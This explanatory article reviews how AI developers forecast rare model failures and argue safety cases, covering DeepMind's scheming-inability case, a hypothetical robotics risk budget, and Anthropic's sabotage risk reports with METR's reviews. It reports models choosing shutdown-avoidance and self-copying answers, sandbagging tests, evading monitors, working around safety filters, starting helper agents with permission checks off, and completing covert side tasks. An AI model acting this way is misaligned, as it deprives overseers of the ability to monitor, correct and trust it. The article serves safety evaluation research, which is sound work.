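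The remaining experiments had no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions with which a business sets up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked it 107 two-choice questions, each with one answer in which the model sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. The errors in the table are small, partly because many system prompts already produced the bad answer during the test. On questions where no system prompt in the test had produced it with a probability above one half, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged p over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. They also warned that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work. Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions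 in AISI's exercise, which supports the warning.

All of these are point forecasts, and Jones and colleagues left uncertainty ranges to later work. If 72% of forecasts like the one in the invented example also fell within a factor of ten of the true value, the forecast of 6.5% would mean a 72% chance that the true value was between 0.65% and 65%, and a 28% chance that it was outside that range. A developer who bears the burden of proof would have to show that 65% was acceptable.

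### When the line misses

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution. They suggested a developer could approximate this with records of past use or a small trial release. But users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers learn. The experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt their queries to the model's earlier answers.

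An attacker who rewords a failed request is searching for a wording with a high chance of getting a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without any tricks. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. A forecast that assumes queries are drawn at random will be too low for an attacker who tries 25 versions of a request and keeps the best one.

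The test sample must also include the rare kinds of query that produce the highest scores. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works especially well. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 90,000 queries in use will almost certainly contain several. If the test misses the trick, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them extends the wrong pattern.

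Schwarzer and Niekum worked out how such problems add up. They split the error of the forecast (forecast minus actual worst score) into three main parts:

error ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from which queries happen to be in the test. When the developer uses the ten highest scores, T tends to push the forecast up, because the standard way of estimating S treats the highest scores as less rare than they typically are and makes the line too steep. This probably explains part of why Anthropic's forecasts tended to be too high. C arises because the true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. G is the gap left by a rare kind of query missing from the test, and it can only make the forecast too low.

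Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050, and it was too low by a factor of about 60. Anthropic tried to extrapolate much further than this eightfold increase. The queries in Anthropic's misuse experiments came from one model following one set of instructions, and they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

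A forecast can be wrong even when the test queries resemble real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in the tail, once the number of queries is large enough. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the regular pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies across a set of prompts more than anything about the model. If they are right, a line that fits one company's test set is no evidence that a line will fit another's. These forecasts also assume that the model responds to a test query as it would to the same query from a customer.

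Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become predictable by failing more often. Without them, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the approach would work on a frontier model.

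Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, which may be the more practical answer. A developer would track the highest p among real queries, refit the line as the data grow, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This also lets the developer notice when users' queries start to differ from the test queries. The approach resembles the staged entry into service that software engineers have suggested for aircraft.

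### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2025) did earlier work on this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024. They estimated how often an input drawn from a precisely specified distribution would make a small model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its most likely output. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects the estimate for that search, with extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's internal values. Importance sampling did better, and both beat simple random testing. Anthropic instead forecast broader behaviours of commercial models.

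Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p for a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a reply. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely have contained no harmful reply.

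In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It would also remove Anthropic's reliance on one harmful answer written in advance, which they criticise. They also forecast the worst p in a larger set of queries well, but the test was fairly easy. The larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, and they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both.

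Pernice and Aranguri also start from an unsafe version, but they blend it with the original model in varying proportions. The logarithm of the rate of harmful replies falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share grows, so they measure the rate in blends where harmful replies are common and extend the line to the pure original. With Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. They tested whether the method could distinguish requests that sometimes produce harmful replies from requests that never did in 100,000 attempts. A method can do this well and still misjudge the rates, which a safety case depends on.

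These two methods need access to the model's inner workings or its word probabilities, which an outside reviewer may lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate the chance of an extremely long reply, for example, the researchers find the prompts that give the longest 10% of replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as long, find the longest 10% of those, and repeat. Six steps reach an event with a chance of one in a million. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. But they tested only for excessive length, using prompts that were strings of tokens produced by a mathematical rule. The researchers warn that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing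 models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

Which estimator is best depends on which errors cost more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, built a scoring rule in which the user sets that cost. At one setting, which matches the rule that Wu and Hilton used, the penalty for reporting r when the true probability is q is

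q/r − log(q/r) − 1.

Reporting a tenth of the true value incurs a penalty of about 6.7, and reporting ten times the true value incurs a penalty of about 1.4. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their own estimator, which uses a chain of steps like the one above, usually scored best. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method could score best because its estimates tended to be too high. A regulator comparing such estimates therefore has to decide first how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

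Importance sampling and chains of steps both work by producing many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be dangerous. A harmful paragraph can stay on the tester's computer, but an agent with internet access can do damage during the test, as AISI found. Extrapolating from near misses avoids this danger. For such an agent, however, p would have to cover a long sequence of actions, and the forecasts by Anthropic and by Angell and colleagues cover only single replies.

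## Google DeepMind's inability case and an attempt to put a number on it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted what its model would be unable to do rather than how often it would misbehave. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer never intended. They accepted that the model might have such goals and claimed only that it lacked the skill to act on them. With an inability argument like this one, the developer does not have to prove what goals the model has, which is a harder problem.

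### The argument and its tests

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing how companies train, deploy and oversee language models; using that knowledge to get something done; and seeking new information about one's own situation.

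Phuong and colleagues justified the stealth requirement by comparing the model with an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they cited expert consensus. The harms they considered would come from a model that works inside the company and sabotages its code, research or decisions.

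The evidence about Gemini's abilities came from tests on simplified stand-ins for real sabotage. Five tasks measured stealth, such as whether the model could hide traces of what it had done, get past an automated monitor or steer a person's decision unnoticed. DeepMind's team judged the results against how well people did on the same tasks. Eleven tasks measured situational awareness, and most of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its job. The team judged these results against a threshold pass rate. It described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

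The team concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, though the stealth results were mixed. On the decision task, models swayed people's choices undetected 35–56% of the time, and the model outperformed people on two of the five stealth tasks. DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case and reports that an experimental version did not reach the company's alert threshold. DeepMind sets this threshold low enough that, if a model stays below it, the company can assume models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level.

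### What the outside reviewers found

Six outside reviewers later spent about four person-months on the case (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who assess their own work. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it. They then listed defeaters, modelled the system, traced routes to harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

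Their method, Assurance 2.0, aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method with John Rushby, was on the review team, so the review was independent of DeepMind but not of the method it applied.

The review lists 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind's team had already noted. Several concern scope. In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more than scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold at a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

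#### Does harm require both abilities?

The reviewers argued that a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions. A model that understood its situation but lacked stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than just one.

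They also gave historical examples of harm that required no stealth. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses.

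These examples are stronger evidence against the broad claim than against the narrow one. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents. The CrowdStrike outage does refute the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Such accidents are relevant to scheming because a saboteur could disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, which may take much less than exceptional stealth.

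The comparison with employees has other weaknesses, several of which DeepMind had acknowledged. A model works faster than a person, can produce more code than anyone has time to read, and may be better at programming than its reviewer. Many copies of the same model may also fail in the same way at once. DeepMind offered no evidence that its oversight would work despite these differences.

#### What the failed tests show

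To weigh each test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. Two of the five stealth tasks provided useful evidence for DeepMind's claim, one contributed little, and two were weak evidence against it. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks were variations on the configuration file problem, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

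An invented example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a given test 95% of the time, and that a model with it fails 60% of the time, because it is clumsy with the tools or fails on purpose. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. For an assessor who starts at 50%, the probability rises as follows:

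| Independent failures | Probability that the model lacks awareness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 11 | 99% |

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. If the model sandbags whenever it recognises a test, all eleven failures have the same cause and together are little stronger evidence than one failure. DeepMind listed sandbagging as a possible problem but, according to the reviewers, took no measures against it.

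The tests also examined mainly the bare model. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment as eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. An agent with a memory can learn about its surroundings over many sessions, but most of the awareness tests lasted one session. An agent can also combine steps that look harmless separately. A test of the bare model may therefore underestimate what the whole system can do.

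The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it as research. If it was research, the complaints about missing hazard records and risk targets matter less. The doubts about overlapping tests and sandbagging apply either way, because they concern whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and regarded its gaps as typical of the field.

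Most of their recommendations would make such gaps easier to find. Developers should state which decision a case supports, define the system and its surroundings, explain how they chose their thresholds, and say what would invalidate the case. They should also provide evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can veto a release. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's, so that they do not miss a risk just because the developer did.

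### Whether the inability claim still holds

DeepMind claimed only that its case would hold for immediate successors over about four months, so the case expired in 2025. The reviewers pointed out that an inability argument is especially likely to go out of date, because the missing abilities are also commercially useful. An agent that understands its situation is better at its job, and creative planning helps with legitimate work as well as concealment, so a developer who relies on a model's lack of these abilities is usually also working to add them.

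By August 2026, a second team led by Barrett thought that inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), cited the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents had shown when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident makes inability a poor default assumption, although it involved another company's models and does not show how a newer Gemini would do on DeepMind's tests. The 2025 results cannot support an inability claim for a current model, so a developer who wanted to make that claim again would need new tests that deal better with sandbagging.

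### A risk budget for a robotics firm

Barrett's second team tried to use DeepMind's case as part of a larger one. They invented RobotCorp, a firm whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories, and which wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product software. They left the RobotCorp case unfinished because they were mainly studying how to check that a decision-maker understands a safety case, but it is still a useful example of how someone might attach a probability to scheming.

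DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp, because a loss of $1 billion is 100 times the firm's limit. The case also assumed oversight by DeepMind, which customers do not receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that it was really a control argument, one that relies on safeguards around the model to prevent harm. They recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which the case holds, as makers of railway and car parts already do.

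RobotCorp's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm through three months of use. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. This limit covers smaller harms than DeepMind's does, but the probability it allows is not especially low. If a thousand firms each just met it, together they would cause about one such harm every two and a half years.

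The case divides the limit among the possible sources of harm, like a budget:

| Source of harm | Limit | What the case provides |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Nothing; left to a separate case |
| Mistakes by the agent, without malice | 1 in 40,000 | Nothing; left to a separate case |
| Scheming by the agent, without malice | 1 in 40,000 | Detailed argument, with most of the evidence still to be gathered |
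| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

Harm without human malice therefore has a limit of 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming. The limits can be added because, for any two events A and B,

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

This holds whether or not the events are independent. However, the addition requires every possible harm to belong to at least one branch, because a harm that fits none gets no share of the budget and no scrutiny. RobotCorp assigns a harm with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause, but the team had not tested this rule on mixed cases, such as an agent that manipulates an employee.

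The team assigned three-quarters of the permitted risk to the branches on malice and mistakes, but made no argument for either branch. It divided the scheming branch into harm through product code and harm through the firm's other systems, such as its finances. It gave product code the branch's entire limit of 1 in 40,000 and set no number for the other systems, so the branch meets its limit only if the risk from those systems is zero. The team also acknowledged that it had not derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000, whereas the FAA derives its limit for a single failure from a target for the whole aircraft.

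#### Where the evidence would come from

The product-code argument has three parts: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, code checks will catch harmful changes, and physical limits on the robot will prevent injury if bad code gets through. The team expected to drop the inability part from later versions because it has many defeaters. They also withdrew DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on a model as on a person, because nobody could measure it. They replaced it with E, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks catch.

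To measure E, testers would have to imitate an opponent who codes at least as well as the firm's best reviewer and has read the entire codebase. They would plant faults, some spread over two to five separate changes, and count how many the checks missed. They would also compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation of a change with reviewers who do not. The firm would trigger a real alarm to find out how quickly it could suspend the agent and withdraw its code, but none of these tests had been run.

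A simple calculation shows how such results could support a limit. Suppose the firm assumes the worst, that the agent will certainly try to plant harmful code. If the checks miss 1% of attempts and the physical controls fail to prevent harm in 0.25% of the cases that get through, the probability of harm from one attempt is

0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000.

By the 3/n rule, testers could support the 1% figure with 300 planted changes and no misses, and the 0.25% figure with 1,200 trials of the physical controls and no failures. Testing the combined limit directly would take about 120,000 deployments without harm.

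This works only if the firm suspends the agent as soon as it catches an attempt. Otherwise an agent that made ten attempts would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one past the checks. The planted changes must also be as hard to detect as the agent's own, which is the usual problem of whether a test resembles real use.

### How doubt passes up the argument

An assessor can be more or less confident that the limit of 1 in 40,000 holds. Confidence propagation uses confidence in the supporting claims to work out how confident to be in the main claim. Assurance 2.0 has methods for doing this, starting from the evidence at the bottom of the argument, but the team considered the RobotCorp case too immature to apply them.

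When a claim needs every one of its sub-claims to be true, the doubts add up at worst. If d₁ to dₙ are the probabilities that each sub-claim is false, then

P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

If the assessor is 99% confident in each of ten sub-claims, they can be at least 90% confident in all of them together. Multiplying the ten confidence levels gives 90.4%, but that assumes the sub-claims are independent. Similarly, 95% confidence in each of RobotCorp's two test results gives at least 90% confidence in both.

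Independence matters far more when one sub-claim serves as a backup for another. DeepMind's argument requires the model to lack only one of stealth and situational awareness, so it still holds if the assessor is wrong about one of them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both claims are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But both claims rely on the same kind of test. If there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately failed both sets of tests, and the remaining errors are independent, that probability rises to about 5.3%. The second claim then reduces the chance of error from 10% to about 5.3%, instead of to 1%.

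The multiplication in RobotCorp's product-code argument has the same weakness. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something disables both the code checks and the physical controls, the probability of harm is at least 1 in 1,000, which is 40 times the limit. The team therefore kept the physical controls independent of software and denied the agent access to the systems that check its code. They also did not count a checking tool as independent if the agent had helped write it.

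#### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can also fail because of a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for this when the claimed risk is very small:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that the scheming argument, if it is sound, really does limit the risk to 1 in 40,000. Suppose also that it has a 1% chance of being flawed and that a flawed argument leaves a 1% chance of harm. The total is then

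0.000025 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000125, or about 1 in 8,000.

About 80% of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Better physical controls of the kind the argument already covers would barely help, since even eliminating the 1 in 40,000 risk would leave a total of 1 in 10,000. If the argument about mistakes had the same weakness, the limit for harm without malice could rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,000.

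The answer depends heavily on the two 1% figures, which are only illustrations. A 1% chance of a flaw looks too low for an argument that outsiders have not examined, given that reviewers found ten defeaters that DeepMind's team had not listed. A 10% chance would raise the total to about 1 in 1,000. But the chance of harm if the argument is flawed could be much lower than 1%, because a model may have no tendency to sabotage anything. If it were 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 39,000, close to the original claim. Anyone who relies on a very small number therefore needs some evidence about what happens when the argument fails.

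### Whether to give a number at all

The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommended that developers set a maximum tolerable probability of harm and show that the remaining risk of each hazard falls below its target. Without a target, nobody can say how strong the evidence needs to be. RobotCorp's budget supports this view. Even unfinished, it showed that one route to harm had no allowance and that most of the permitted risk depended on arguments nobody had written.

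Yet Barrett and colleagues graded DeepMind's evidence in words rather than numbers, because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related. Anthropic's risk reports also grade overall risk in words. Declining to estimate a risk numerically is compatible with setting a limit on it, because a limit is a decision about what to tolerate, whereas an estimate requires evidence, but the limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether the system meets it.

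Assurance 2.0 deals with this by requiring an assessor to check that the argument is valid and that no known defeater undermines it before asking how confident to be. A doubt may remain only if somebody has assessed the risk it poses, disclosed that risk and explained why it is acceptable. DeepMind's case had unresolved defeaters, so the reviewers did not calculate a confidence level for it. A percentage would have implied that the argument was basically sound and merely uncertain.

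Someone who favours numbers could reply that every real case has unresolved doubts and a manager must still decide. A rough probability can show which doubt deserves the most work, as the flawed-argument formula does. This seems a good reason to calculate one for internal use, but not to present it as proof of safety. The rule about known defeaters also cannot cover defeaters nobody has found. The formula at least gives those some weight, though no data determine how much.

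Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, raise a more basic objection, which is that nobody can list all the catastrophes to which an analyst should assign probabilities. A simple insurance model writes the total loss over a period as

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the random number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use it, an insurer must know roughly how large each loss could be, which requires some idea of what might happen. In medicine this is often possible, because doctors know what liver damage looks like before they test whether a new drug causes it. For advanced AI, some of the important events may be ones that nobody has yet imagined.

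RobotCorp's team came across this problem when they compared their case with British government guidance on disloyal employees and found routes to harm that they had not considered. The agent might influence staff, teach a malicious employee new skills or help an outsider gain access. Without this comparison, the total could have looked complete even though it made no explicit allowance for these routes.

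Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would remain independent and repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive.

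This process should make the list of dangers longer and discourage people from assuming that the future will resemble the past. It may also reduce exaggerated fears, because a writer has to explain how a catastrophe would happen. But the underwriters would still have no record of similar events to use in estimating a probability, and a longer list does not show how many dangers are still missing. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

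Because they lacked evidence, RobotCorp's team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and tests that a later deployment decision would need. For that purpose, 1 in 40,000 is a reasonable design target, because engineers can use it to work out roughly how good the code checks and physical limits must be. It would become a forecast only after the tests had been run, and the firm would still need to argue that the tests covered the ways the agent might cause harm.

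## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

In its risk reports, Anthropic makes predictions about models that its staff and customers already use. It grades the risk in words, rather than with a number like the 1 in 40,000 target for RobotCorp's hypothetical product. Its first reports were about sabotage, which here means harm that a model does on its own initiative while working for an organisation, such as deliberately doing safety research badly or hiding a flaw in code.

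### From a pilot to regular reports

Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, using evidence gathered up to 20 August. No release depended on it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, required a safety case of this kind only for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 did not. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, lead author Bowman (2025) said the work still took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

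*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An action is misaligned if it serves an aim that the developer never intended. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. The pilot report was therefore partly a forecast about models that nobody had yet assessed.

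By February 2026 it had become harder to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below it, but conceded that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP introduced Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models, which Anthropic said would "quantify risk". In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

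### How Anthropic reached "very low" for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 starts from general reasons to expect little sabotage of any kind. As METR (2026) restates them, they include these claims:

1. Any model that Anthropic trains by its standard methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues coherently.
2. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
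3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

Anthropic based the first claim on its experience with earlier models, on the incentives that training creates, and on how difficult it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. For the second, it used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of use by staff and trial customers, and outside tests. It accepted that the model showed limited misalignment in particular contexts. It also considered whether training had in effect taught the model to pass the assessment, and judged this risk to be small. The third claim is an inability argument, which Anthropic supported partly with evidence of the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. Anthropic also had to address evaluation awareness for this claim.

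Anthropic then went through specific routes to harm, naming the factors that would hinder the model on each route and estimating how strong each factor was. The pilot had used nine routes, which the team chose as representative examples rather than a complete list. The hindering factors matter because, as Bowman said, the models of 2025 could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Anthropic therefore could not rely, as DeepMind had, on inability alone.

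An invented calculation shows how such claims combine. Suppose that, before any testing, an assessor sees a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals. Suppose also that the assessment would expose such goals 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has dangerous goals is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If a model with such goals had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and contributing to a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 1 in 19,000. If the model were better at hiding dangerous goals, so that the assessment exposed them only half the time, the same clean result would leave a 2.6% probability that it had them. The overall risk would then rise to about 1 in 3,900, so the second claim provides little assurance without the third.

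Anthropic published no such calculation to support its verdict, and it is unclear whether the company would call 1 in 3,900 "very low", "low" or something higher.

### What the words mean

Anthropic's later documents call the same kind of danger "alignment risk". Its ratings since the pilot have been:

| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (pilot) | Very low, but not fully negligible |
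| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Risk Report on the company's models | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

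The last two rows show a real change on the same scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm "as low rather than very low". It attaches no probability to either term, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The FAA gives a rate per flight hour with its verbal description of a catastrophic failure, but "low" has no such unit. It could refer to the risk from one model or from all of them together, over a month of use or several years.

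An error in June showed how little the two terms differ. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Two months later, the company deliberately changed its wording from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but kept its risk rating at "very low". According to the Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the assessment had not changed since Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also relies on a comparison, stating that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work, but if Anthropic rated the older model too favourably, the error carries over to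 the newer model's rating.

#### Why the rating changed

Anthropic says it moved its rating to "low" because uncertainty had increased after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the same reason. The August Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic did not find its own incidents until later that month. The rating therefore took account of evidence from after that period.

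More uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if nobody finds that the model has become worse. In the invented calculation, the risk rose fivefold because the assessor lost confidence in the assessment. Anthropic's change looks similar, because the September test results were mixed. In an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall and better than Mythos 5. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from use by Anthropic's own staff, the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. It did so while trying to finish the user's task. At just under that rate, ten million completions would contain nearly 1,000 such cases.

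In the September results on concealment, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The result also weakens the third claim in the Opus 4.6 argument, that the model could not hide its goals.

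Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use despite the new rating. It did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, which it calls "Model 2", but Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. Since Anthropic released models at both "very low" and "low", an outsider cannot infer from either rating where the acceptance criterion lies.

### What METR saw and what it disputed

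METR reviewed the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and part of the February Risk Report. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) received a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. METR also drew on public research, its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and early results from unreleased tests. It had not made those measurements for the review, but they informed its view of the model's capabilities and of how readily Anthropic's recent models cheat.

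The text changed during the reviews. METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised another review if any further change materially affected its opinion. METR (2026) did the same in May for the February Risk Report. Anyone who cites METR's opinion therefore has to check which version METR reviewed.

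The May review covered a different risk, that models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

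The survey's small size is one problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had given the reassuring answer, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A more serious problem, which a larger survey would not have solved, is that the survey measures what employees believe about a model, while the claim is about what the model can do. Employees may know things that a benchmark does not measure, but they also work for the company whose model they are judging and may share the same blind spots.

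METR's objection undermines the evidence but does not show that the risk was high. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's latest rating of this risk. Anthropic wrote that it "continued" to rate the risk as low, although in February it had called the risk "very low".

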